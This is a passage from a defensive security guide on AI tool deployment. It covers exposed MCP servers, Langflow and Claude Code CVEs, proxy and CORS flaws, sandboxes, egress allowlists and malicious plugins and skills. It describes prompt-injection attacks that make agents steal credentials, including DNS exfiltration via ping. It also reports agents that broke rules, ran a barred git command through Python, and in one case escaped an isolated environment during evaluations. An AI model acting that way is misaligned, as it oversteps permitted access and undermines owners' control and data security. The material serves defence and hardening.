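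| 28 October | CVE-2026-93680 | Improper authentication | 1.0.0–1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |

According to IBM's version ranges, an owner who installed each of the first three fixes the day it was announced would still have had the October flaw. Even a careful owner could have chosen a vulnerable new release, because Langflow published 1.12.8, which has the flaw, on the same day as 1.13.0. As with the earlier Langflow flaws, one unchanged firewall rule would have kept strangers out the whole time.

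A login inside a tool is weaker than a proxy or firewall partly because every feature has to apply it correctly. Langflow's failures were in particular places, such as one MCP feature or one default setting, while the login on the main page may have worked. A proxy or firewall checks each request before it reaches any feature, so it also protects features added later. IBM says that exploiting CVE-2026-9198, the flaw attackers used in the summer, required automatic login to be on and the vulnerable feature to be accessible over the network. An owner could turn off automatic login or block network access to the feature.

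A VPN gateway or an authenticating proxy usually accepts connections from the whole internet, and if it fails, it can expose every tool behind it. Each tool's own login should therefore stay on, with a strong password. According to IBM, Langflow did not properly limit password guesses in versions up to 1.9.6.

### Counting exposed servers

Four groups have scanned the internet for MCP servers. Their totals differ mainly because their methods do.

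Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a scan by the security company Knostic. Its researchers used more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,862 servers. They checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. The post is undated, but its remark that adoption still had a long way to go suggests that it came before the others.

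The scanning company Censys built its own probe and began collecting data on 24 April 2026. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses in 56 countries as of 28 April. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000 services. Most of that increase probably came from the new probe finding servers that already existed, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast people were installing them.

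Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, started with 28,715 candidate servers from the search engines Shodan and FOFA. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, an independent researcher, combined eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers over four runs.

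| Scan | Date | Servers found | Share open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Undated | 1,862 | All 119 in the sample |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233, or 40.55% |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | 640 | 106 of the 464 found on 21 July, or 23% |

Goldberg's 100% is a poor estimate of how many MCP servers lack a login, because the researchers had searched for servers that answered an opening message without one. Censys's probe, likewise, could read a server's tools only if the server let strangers do so, and Censys acknowledges that this method would have missed servers using the protocol's login properly. Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% is more informative because they also counted 2,428 servers that used OAuth, a standard for logging in through another service, and 2,312 that used a fixed key. It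 may still be too high, since servers that rejected the opening message could have dropped out of the count. Padilla's often-quoted figure of 91.8% is for servers without OAuth, some of which required a key instead.

Many servers have no login because the protocol does not enforce authentication. The first version, in November 2024, did not require a login for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1 as the framework for logins over the web, but developers can still leave authentication out and have a working server.

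Logins can also be flawed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth (not the same 119 as Knostic's) and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many of these flaws can be exploited only if a legitimate user clicks a misleading link and approves access, so they are harder to exploit than a missing login. The researchers couldn't test another 316 servers because of strict company access controls. Those servers are probably among the best protected, so the true share of OAuth servers with flaws is likely below 100%.

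Scans of the public internet can't count servers on private networks or behind firewalls, but an intruder on a company's network could easily find them. Scans also can't always distinguish decoys from real servers. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that offered what looked like database settings and many keys. Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy or a test, because none of the data appeared genuine.

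A list of tools also doesn't show that the tools work. Censys put 687 services in a group that offers control of the underlying system, and roughly 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". Censys inferred these capabilities from the names without calling any tools. Many of these servers may be unfinished projects or may require a key to use their tools. Padilla called tools with test inputs on 414 servers, and the testing program reported signs that 38 of them would let a caller run unintended commands. After manual review, 68 findings of all kinds led to reports to the maintainers.

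Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-records system meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A firewall rule would have kept strangers out even though the owner had forgotten to require a login. Nobody knows how many similar servers are among the thousands of harmless ones.

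Scan results also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Some owners may have closed a port and others may have deleted a demonstration, but a scanner can't tell the difference.

### Web pages that connect to the loopback address

Binding a local tool to the loopback address doesn't keep out the user's own browser, which runs on the same machine. If a web page can make the browser send the tool a request, it arrives from 127.0.0.1 like any other local request. A firewall at the edge of the network never handles the request because it doesn't cross the network.

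Browsers let a page from one site send certain requests to other addresses, but the page normally can't read the replies. They block many other requests unless the receiving server permits them through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* reports that OpenCode started a server without a login on users' machines, with CORS settings loose enough for any website to run commands with the user's permissions. Version 1.0.216 fixed this.

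Hostile websites could do harm only if the server was running, accepted requests without a login, and permitted requests from any website. Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped them. NVD lists other programs on the same machine as a separate danger. Stricter CORS settings alone would not have stopped those programs, but a login would have. On a shared machine, they include programs run by other users.

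Langflow had a similar problem. According to IBM's July bulletin on automatic login, loose CORS settings could let any website steal the administrator's token. A developer who followed the usual advice and kept Langflow on the loopback address may therefore still have been vulnerable while browsing.

A local server that only one application uses is safer over stdio, because web pages have no address to send requests to. If a tool needs an address, it should require a secret that the browser doesn't attach automatically and accept requests only from named websites.

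### Proxies that make strangers look local

Some tools relax their checks for connections from the same machine, on the assumption that these come from the owner. If the owner puts a reverse proxy on that machine, the proxy connects to the tool over the loopback address, so every request it forwards appears local.

This happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program formerly called Clawdbot. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's receiver for messages from the BlueBubbles messaging service treated any request from the loopback address as authenticated. If the owner put a proxy in front of it, anyone who could connect to the proxy could send messages without the password the owner had set.

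The maintainers had already dealt with the same assumption elsewhere in the program. Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* stopped the server from treating a connection as local if it carried a proxy's headers but came from a proxy the owner had not listed. If the owner had also turned off the login, the server rejected the connection. HKU's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a university security alert, counted more than 900 copies online without authentication. The alert doesn't give the number exposed because of a proxy.

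An authenticating proxy needs more care because it usually identifies the logged-in user to the tool by adding a header to the request. A client that can connect directly and write that header itself can impersonate any user. OpenClaw's documentation tells owners to list the proxy's addresses, block direct remote access with a firewall, and have a local proxy remove or overwrite any identity headers from clients.

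Even a correctly configured proxy can forward a request that its user never meant to send. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, which did not check which website a connection came from if it arrived through a trusted proxy. A hostile page open in an administrator's browser could connect through the proxy and get the administrator's access, because the proxy had already accepted their login.

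### Attackers inside the VPN

An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can usually use its VPN connection. If an agent server inside the VPN requires no login, that attacker can use it as easily as one on the public internet.

The risk to an agent server grows with the number of devices that can connect to it. For illustration, suppose that 400 devices can join a company's VPN, and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one device is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. If a rule lets only ten of those devices connect to the agent server, the chance that at least one of the ten is compromised is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. The 5% figure is too low, since an attacker who controls one laptop may be able to take over another, but the rule still helps a great deal. It also takes little effort if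 the team that uses the server is small.

This is also why a tool behind a VPN needs its own login, and why its accounts shouldn't all be administrators. Private addresses can also be more exposed than their owners believe. Censys found a server, apparently running on a personal laptop, that was reachable from the internet through an endpoint of the VPN service Tailscale. The server advertised tools for running commands and reading the clipboard.

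### A configuration checklist

A team with a shared server needs all seven steps on this list, but someone who uses AI tools alone on one laptop needs only the inventory, the local connection and the login.

1. **List every AI tool that accepts connections, with its address and port.** Then try to connect from a device outside the company's network, and again from an ordinary laptop inside it. For an MCP server, ask for the list of tools without credentials. Trent recommends treating any list that opens as a finding. This takes a few hours the first time, and the team has to repeat it regularly because people keep adding servers.

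2. **Keep single-user tools local.** Use stdio where the tool supports it and the loopback address otherwise. The cost is that colleagues and other devices can't connect without a tunnel, and on a shared machine the loopback address is open to the other users.

3. **Publish container ports only on the loopback address, unless another machine needs them.** This is a small change to the container's settings, but the team must recreate the container, and any monitoring program that connected from another machine will stop working.

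4. **Refuse incoming connections by default, using a firewall outside the machine.** Give every exception an owner and an end date, which would have closed the support team's port after the contractor's weekend. Somebody has to handle requests for access, and people whose home address changes will sometimes find themselves locked out.

5. **Put shared servers behind a VPN or an authenticating proxy, and admit only the people who use them.** Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that Sysdig likewise advises against exposing Langflow directly to the internet. The team has to manage accounts and patch another program. Outside services that send messages to the tool will also stop working unless the team opens a narrow path for them, with its own password.

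6. **Configure the proxy and the tool together.** List the proxy's address in the tool, overwrite identity headers that come from clients, and block every route around the proxy. The settings are easy to break, so the team should repeat the outside connection test after each change.

7. **Keep the tool's own login on, turn off automatic login, and accept requests only from named websites.** Users have to sign in, and some browser integrations may break. For Langflow, this means upgrading to at least 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default. Before upgrading, the team should back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, and prepare existing accounts for password sign-in. If the upgrade locks them out, they should follow Langflow's recovery steps, because deleting and reinstalling it can permanently remove their flows.

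## Confining what a compromised tool can touch and contact

Confinement restricts which files, programs and network addresses a tool can use, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of the tool through a flaw in its code or a prompt injection. This protection matters when closed ports fail to stop the attacker or, as on Ines's laptop, offer no protection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that ordinary software has to limit what a model can do, which is much the same conclusion David C reached about prompt injection. The paper proposes restricting models from outside, as an operating system does with programs it has no reason to trust. Many settings that AI tools call "permissions" don't restrict anything from outside.

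### Three meanings of "permission"

An instruction to the model is the weakest form of confinement. If a developer writes "never open the passwords file" in a rule file, the model will usually comply, but the rule does not block access to the file. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes agents that broke an instruction, apologised and soon broke it again. These accounts come from first-hand experience and other people's reports, so they don't show how often this happens. Prompt injection makes such violations more likely.

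With an approval prompt, the tool shows the user a command and runs it only if the user agrees. This works if the tool asks before it acts and the user reads the prompt. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give in to "allow all" sooner or later. Even a conscientious developer will miss some hostile commands. If a developer spots 95% of them and an attacker presents ten, the probability that the developer approves at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming each is spotted or missed independently.

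Tools also run commands their makers consider harmless without asking for approval. Claude Code at one time did this with `ping`, which checks whether another machine responds. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a hostile instruction in a code file could make it use `ping` to leak keys from a settings file. Agents can also get around lists of forbidden commands. Vyskočil and colleagues mention agents that were barred from running git, the program developers use to track changes to code, but ran it through a Python script.

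A limit enforced by the operating system doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or start a connection and refuses those outside the limit. According to Anthropic, this boundary holds whatever the model runs, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

| Kind of permission | What enforces it | If a prompt injection misleads the model | If the tool's own code has a flaw |
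|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model | The model may ignore it | No protection |
| Approval prompt | The tool, then the user | Works if the tool asks and the user reads | Fails if the flaw lets the tool act before asking |
| Operating-system limit around the commands the agent runs | The kernel | Holds for commands, not for the tool's other features | Doesn't cover the tool's own process |
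| Operating-system limit around the whole tool | The kernel | Holds | Holds, if the tool can't change the limit |

A developer who relies on a "sandbox" therefore needs to know which of the last two rows it belongs in.

### Files, processes and network

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the shell commands the agent runs and every program those commands start. The operating system enforces the boundary, through Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows.

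Inside the sandbox, commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Some project files stay read-only, including Claude Code's own settings, editor settings and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. A command that could change those files could plant something that later runs outside the sandbox. By default, commands can read nearly the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of such files to block.

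Sandboxed commands can connect to the network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and the list of allowed domains starts empty.

Several parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so blocking a folder in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening files there. Hooks (commands that the user or a project sets to run at certain moments) and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

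Suppose Ines's agent is Claude Code, and she turns on the sandbox but still lets the agent work without prompts. The hostile rule file sends the agent looking for credentials, and it can find her cloud login because commands can read her home folder. In the mode that skips prompts, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands contact unlisted hosts unless she has set a strict allowlist. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may rerun it outside the sandbox without asking. The theft would probably succeed despite the sandbox.

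Even if Ines blocked reads outside the project, set the strict allowlist and turned off the unsandboxed retry, the agent's web-fetching tool would still be outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* concludes that the command sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work and recommends enclosing the whole process.

OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the sandbox is on by default, and that commands have no network access and can write only to the project and temporary folders. The git folder and Codex's own settings folder are read-only. But if a user turns on network access without also turning on a separate proxy feature, commands have unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI, too, describes its sandbox as a limit on commands the model generates.

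A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings, and a hostile project may include its own. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off. Administrators can now make the sandbox compulsory, in which case Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen it. They should also set Claude Code to refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable, because by default it then runs commands without one.

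### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The easiest way to confine an entire tool is to run it under a separate user account on the computer. The operating system then blocks the tool from opening the owner's private files. The tool can still contact any network address and read any files the owner has left open to other accounts.

A container shares the host's kernel, but a tool inside it can access only the folders that the owner mounts (makes available) there. A virtual machine isolates the tool further because it has its own kernel. Docker Sandboxes use small virtual machines for this reason, according to guidance from the University of Cambridge.

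| Boundary | Files the tool can reach | Outgoing network | What it shares with the host | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Its own and any that other accounts may read | Open unless a firewall restricts that account | Kernel and installed programs | Low |
| Container | Its own and mounted folders | Usually open until the owner adds a firewall | Kernel | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Its own and shared folders | Usually open until the owner adds a firewall | Hardware | High |

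Anthropic also offers a lighter option, the sandbox runtime, which puts the whole Claude Code process inside the same kind of boundary as its command sandbox. It blocks all network access until the owner lists the domains to allow. It is still in beta, and its settings format may change.

Anything the owner puts inside these boundaries can still leak. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns that if the agent works without permission prompts, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Claude Code's own login. Anthropic therefore advises against mounting SSH keys or cloud credentials there. Agents have also escaped from isolated environments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports one such incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations, so the boundary itself needs patches too.

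Project files can also carry an attack out of the container, because the agent normally has to change code that the developer later runs directly on the laptop. Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, addresses this with a second copy of the repository.

Each task in Terok runs in its own container, which has no administrator rights on the host, or in a small virtual machine, an option the developers still call experimental. The agent can install software and run commands there without asking. Terok has three further safeguards outside the container:

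- A firewall blocks every outgoing connection that the user hasn't approved, by domain name or IP address. It keeps a log and asks about new destinations through desktop notifications.
- A git gateway holds a local copy of the project. The agent sends its work to this copy, and the user decides what to pass on to the real repository.
- A credential vault keeps the real keys away from the agent and adds them to requests on the way out.

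Terok's designers treat the model, the instructions it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, but they trust the host computer, its kernel and the container software. They do not try to defend against a malicious model provider, since the provider receives the code and can send back commands.

The gateway still relies on the user to review the finished work for hidden malicious code, which the designers admit is not trivial. Reviewing the result is easier than approving every command, because the agent may make dozens of small changes to produce it. Terok's firewall notifications are also approval prompts, so a tired user can approve an attacker's address. Unlike command approval, though, the firewall can refuse the connection even if the agent's own code is compromised.

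### Outgoing-traffic allowlists

An outgoing-traffic allowlist names the destinations a tool may contact, with everything else refused. Claude Code's proxy handles a connection in this order:

1. A command asks for a host, for example the registry it downloads packages from. The only route available is the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the user's settings determine whether Claude Code asks, refuses or lets it through.
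3. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its IP address, and refuses if the name leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it.

The proxy relies on the hostname that the command gives it. Anthropic warns that because the proxy can't read encrypted traffic, a program can sometimes give an approved hostname and reach a different site. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this, but it takes more work to run and can read everything that passes through it, including passwords.

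Name lookups need the same restrictions as connections. Before a program connects to a domain name, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the corresponding address, and that query may reach a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data placed in the name, even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. The `ping` command leaked keys from Claude Code this way.

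Claude Code's command sandbox avoids this by giving commands no direct network access, so the proxy looks up a name only after approving it. Firewalls around containers often don't restrict DNS lookups. In September 2025, Anthropic's example container firewall blocked unlisted destinations but allowed outgoing DNS and SSH connections. Sending all lookups to a local DNS service that answers only for approved names is better.

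DNS lookups can also undermine a correct list of approved domains, because a domain's owner can change where its name leads and could point it at a private address inside the company. Claude Code has refused names that lead to local addresses such as 127.0.0.1 since version 2.1.284, but allows an approved name to lead to an ordinary private network address. Codex blocks both kinds of address by default. OpenAI says its check reduces the risk without eliminating it, and recommends controls at a lower layer for anyone who expects hostile DNS.

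Even with a perfectly enforced allowlist, an attacker can steal data if a permitted site accepts uploads. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and the allowlist checks only the site, not the account, so a list that includes github.com lets a hijacked agent put stolen files in an attacker's repository. Allowing the model provider's address creates the same risk if the provider lets customers upload files.

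OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how owners can narrow the gap in Codex's cloud version by restricting requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information instead of sending it. This stops ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry a little data in the web address. Terok's git gateway can remove the problem for code hosting, because an agent that works with a local copy of the repository doesn't need access to GitHub unless its other tasks require it.

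The support team's server can have a much shorter list of allowed destinations than a developer's laptop. Its flows need the customer database and two model providers, and perhaps nothing else. Such a list would have blocked the Langflow intruder's attempt to download more malware from a prepared machine. It would not stop a stranger from reading data in the server's reply to their own request, because the reply travels over a connection the stranger opened. Limiting who can connect to the server addresses that case.

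### CVE-2026-21852

In October 2025, Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point found a flaw in how Claude Code opened projects. A project's settings file could change where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code started sending requests before the developer had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the project, and every request carried the developer's provider key. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that opening a hostile project was enough to send the key to an attacker's server. The requests also appeared to include file names and recent notes on code changes.

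The flaw was in an ordinary part of the program. Exploiting it did not require a model to follow a hostile instruction, so the key would have leaked even if the model had resisted prompt injection perfectly.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October, and Anthropic fixed it 61 days later, on 28 December. Claude Code now makes no requests until the developer has answered the dialog. The fix is in version 2.0.65, which people with automatic updates received automatically, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. Anthropic published the CVE on 21 January 2026. An assessment that day in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the official record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation. The researchers published their findings on 25 February.

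A developer could have had several controls in place during those 61 days:

| Control | Would it have kept the key from the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Trust dialog | No. The requests went out before the developer answered. |
| Allowlist for the commands the agent runs | No. Claude Code itself sent the requests, not a command. |
| Rules for the agent's web-fetching tool | No. The requests didn't use that tool. |
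| Allowlist around the whole process, with only the provider's addresses | Yes. The attacker's server isn't on the list. |
| Allowlist around the whole process, with a wide entry such as every site on a hosting service | Only if the attacker's server is somewhere else. |

According to Anthropic, the allowlist for Claude Code itself can be as short as `api.anthropic.com` for a developer who signs in with a provider key. Developers who sign in through a browser also need `claude.ai` and `platform.claude.com`. Any package registries and documentation sites the project needs should be added as specific hosts. With this list in place, the redirected request would have failed, and the developer would have seen that Claude Code could not reach its model, which is a useful warning sign.

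The allowlist must be stored where the project can't change it, such as in a firewall outside the container or a settings file in a folder the tool can't write to. If Claude Code had read its list of allowed hosts from the same project settings, the attacker could have added the hostile server to the list.

This protection was available at the time. Anthropic's example container from September 2025 already had a firewall that allowed only listed domains, including the Claude API, GitHub and the npm package registry. Stealing from a developer who used it would have been much harder, although the firewall also allowed DNS and SSH traffic to any destination, which left a way for some data to get past the list.

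The same boundary would have helped with a related flaw, CVE-2025-59536, which Check Point reported in September 2025. A project could make Claude Code start an MCP server and run the project's commands before the developer had approved anything. In a container with an allowlist, those commands would still have run, but they could have reached only the files in the container and the approved hosts. The damage would therefore have depended on whether the developer had mounted anything valuable.

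### What confinement costs

Some ordinary tasks break inside a sandbox. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's command sandbox, and neither does watchman, a program that some JavaScript tests use to detect changed files. Most database clients and plain SSH can't connect because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections.

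When a tool fails inside the sandbox, the usual fix is to exclude it, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access. If a developer excludes a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. If the tool only needs one more folder or host, allowing just that is safer.

Anthropic's list doesn't include how often tasks fail, and Vyskočil and colleagues present Terok as a proof of concept, without measuring lost time or attacks stopped. Owners can collect their own figures with little effort. According to GitHub, its cloud agent, Copilot, runs behind a firewall by default and adds a warning to the pull request containing its proposed code change when the firewall blocks a request. Counting those warnings for two weeks gives a reasonable idea of what an allowlist breaks and which hosts it lacks.

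The main benefit of a sandbox for users is fewer interruptions, since the tool no longer needs to request approval for commands that can't do much harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer answers 60 prompts a day at ten seconds each, and a sandbox removes 50 of them. That saves a little over eight minutes a day, so the developer would recover four hours of setup time in about 29 working days, not counting any attacks the sandbox prevents. A developer who already approves everything automatically would save no time, but needs the sandbox most.

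Allowlists are harder to maintain for agents than for ordinary programs. A phone app does roughly the same job every day, so its developer can decide in advance what access it needs. An agent may fix a login page in the morning and research a database in the afternoon. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an allowlist covering both tasks permits more than either one needs, and argues for policies that change with the task.

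Claude Code's auto mode can grant network access one command at a time. The agent names the hosts a command needs, a second model reviews them, and only that command can reach the approved hosts. This keeps the permanent list of allowed hosts short, but a model still makes the decision. Vyskočil and colleagues object to such arrangements because an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick two. A strict allowlist turns the feature off, which is the better choice for a machine that holds anything valuable.

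Confinement also can't control how a tool uses the information it legitimately has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and classes six as involving too much access, but all eleven as involving information that flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. The cases were chosen for the paper, so these proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general. The support team does face this problem, though, because its agent has to read customer records and write to customers, and no sandbox can tell whether a reply contains the wrong customer's address.

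## What an extension can do, and how to audit it

A sandbox around an agent's commands usually leaves its extensions outside, so the owner has to decide which extensions to trust before they run.

An extension for an AI tool may declare what access it needs, but its actual access depends on the program that runs it, called the host. Most of these extensions don't work like phone apps, which the phone blocks from using the camera unless the user allows it.

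*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of agent skills, distinguishes what a skill declares, what the host allows, and what happens when an agent uses the skill. Suppose two users install the same skill for fetching weather forecasts, in which the skill's author has hidden an instruction to upload the user's documents. One user's agent runs in a container that can contact only the forecast service, so the upload fails. The other user's agent runs directly on a laptop with no limits, so the skill's author gets the documents.

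Declared permissions are also rare. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 readable skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the agent program OpenClaw, for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running commands or using credentials. They found signs in 85.06% of the skills. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs came from fields in which a skill can declare its access. The rest were patterns in the text, such as a web address, which is weak evidence that a skill will do anything risky. Still, an auditor who read only the declarations would have missed almost all of these signs.

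An editor extension has a manifest, a file that lists the commands it adds and the events that start it but doesn't limit which files it can open. *Protect Your Secrets* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li, 2024) points out that Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has no permission system like the one Android uses for apps.

### Five kinds of extension

A VS Code extension has the same permissions as the editor, so the main safeguards come before it runs. Microsoft's marketplace scans each new extension and update with several antivirus engines and runs it on a clean virtual machine. If Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, VS Code uninstalls it automatically. According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, since version 1.97 the editor has also asked users to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher when they first install one of its extensions. Their confirmation also covers the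 publishers of any extensions it depends on. VS Code automatically trusted the publishers of extensions that were installed before this change, so a developer may trust dozens of publishers without having chosen any of them.

Workspace Trust, the prompt about project folders, limits what a project can do, but it doesn't stop a malicious extension from ignoring those restrictions and running code. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation on this point.

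Plugins for JetBrains code editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA, have the same access as the editor, without fine-grained permissions or a sandbox, according to the company's *Understanding plugin security*. JetBrains staff review every new plugin and update before publication. On installation, the user sees a notice that the plugin's vendor may process personal data. A user asked on the company's support forum, in *Using third-party plugins may involve a plugin vendor processing your personal data*, whether that meant the vendor could receive the user's source code. The notice doesn't mention source code, but a plugin can read it.

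A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine and normally has the user's permissions. The agent may ask before it calls one of the server's tools, but that approval doesn't restrict what the server's own code does between calls. Prompts are also inconsistent. According to VS Code's guide to working with AI, VS Code can start the servers listed in a project's configuration without a separate prompt after a developer trusts the project. In OX Security's tests, GitHub Copilot showed an explicit warning, while Windsurf let an attacker run code without any click from the user. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports a case in which the configured command ran even though the server failed to start, so an error message doesn't mean that the command didn't run.

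A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine, so it can't open files on the user's laptop. It does get whatever data the agent sends and the permissions of the connected account. For example, Microsoft's hosted version lets tools use the identity of the person signed in, according to AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*. This is safer than giving every user one powerful shared account, but an administrator who signs in gives the server administrator rights. The operator can also change what the tools do after the user has approved them.

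An agent skill is mostly text instructions, which the agent carries out with its own access. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that this helps attackers because a malicious package usually acts when somebody installs or loads it, while a malicious skill acts during a task the user asked for. Reading a saved password can then look like part of logging in.

| Kind of extension | What the host enforces while it runs | What the user sees | Does it have the user's full rights? |
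|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code extension | Almost no limits on files, programs or network | A question about the publisher, at the first install | Yes |
| JetBrains plugin | No fine-grained permissions and no sandbox | A notice about personal data | Yes |
| Local MCP server | Usually only the limits of the user's account | Sometimes a trust prompt, then approvals for tool calls | Usually |
| Remote MCP server | The login and the limits of the connected account | Often a sign-in page, then approvals for tool calls | Not on the laptop, but possibly in the connected account |
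| Agent skill | Whatever limits apply to the agent | A description, and on some registries a scan result | As many as the agent has |

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) argues that skills are riskier than older add-ons because they can access the whole system instead of being confined to a browser or editor sandbox. The contrast is fair for browser extensions but wrong for VS Code and JetBrains, whose documentation makes clear that editor extensions already have access to the whole system.

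### Fifteen plugins that worked as advertised

On 16 June 2026, JetBrains received reports that 15 AI plugins on its marketplace were stealing provider keys. JetBrains (2026) says it removed the plugins, closed the seven publisher accounts behind them, and remotely disabled the installed copies. The disabling took effect when a user next restarted the editor, so a plugin would have kept running in an editor that was left open.

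The plugins offered working chat, code review and commit messages. They needed a provider key to call a model, so it seemed normal when they asked for one. When a developer saved the key, the plugin also sent a copy to the attacker's server. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) dates the earliest release to 31 October 2025, 228 days before JetBrains heard about the campaign. Makari works for Aikido, which detected the campaign and sells software to block such plugins.

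The often-repeated figure of almost 70,000 installs is probably too high. Two plugins released on 9 and 10 June account for 53,298 of them, or 76%, although they had been available for only about a week. The other 13 had 16,692 in total. Makari warns that vendors can easily inflate download counts, and also found fake five-star reviews. No source gives the number of keys stolen.

JetBrains says its automated verifier missed the campaign because it checked compatibility and which editor functions a plugin used, and each function looked normal by itself. The company is adding rules that flag unencrypted connections, fixed IP addresses and code that weakens connection security, along with an automatic review of plugins that handle settings resembling cloud keys. These rules closely match the June campaign, so they may be less effective against a plugin written differently.

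A careful developer could easily have approved one of these plugins, because it needed a key for its advertised purpose, worked, and had good reviews. A limit that didn't rely on judging the plugin would have protected developers better. For example, an allowlist for the whole editor's outgoing connections would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server. JetBrains also advises giving plugins narrowly scoped keys with strict spending caps.

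### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, according to Xiong and Zhang. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and that the registry didn't link skills to verified identities.

Koi Security began auditing the registry in late January 2026 and found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it checked, a figure it later raised to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Other researchers extended the analysis and by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole provider keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their ratings and downloads so they could appear above the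 legitimate versions.

The share of malicious skills found was much lower in spring. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills collected on 20 April. An automated analysis flagged 2,473 of them, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running tests and reviewing the evidence by hand. That is about 0.9% of the registry, against 12% in Koi's first audit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Koi audited a much smaller registry during the campaign. The 627 is also a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only the skills that the automated analysis flagged.

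By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable through ClawHub's public records, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. But deleting a skill from a registry doesn't necessarily delete copies that people have already downloaded, so an owner has to look for them on each machine.

*MalSkillBench* reports that 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub repositories (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite before an ordinary-looking task. Such an instruction is a practical warning sign, but a few large campaigns produced most of the sample, so the next campaign may use another trick. A skill that formats documents rarely needs a program from an unfamiliar website, and refusing such requests has little downside.

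### Honest extensions that put their users at risk

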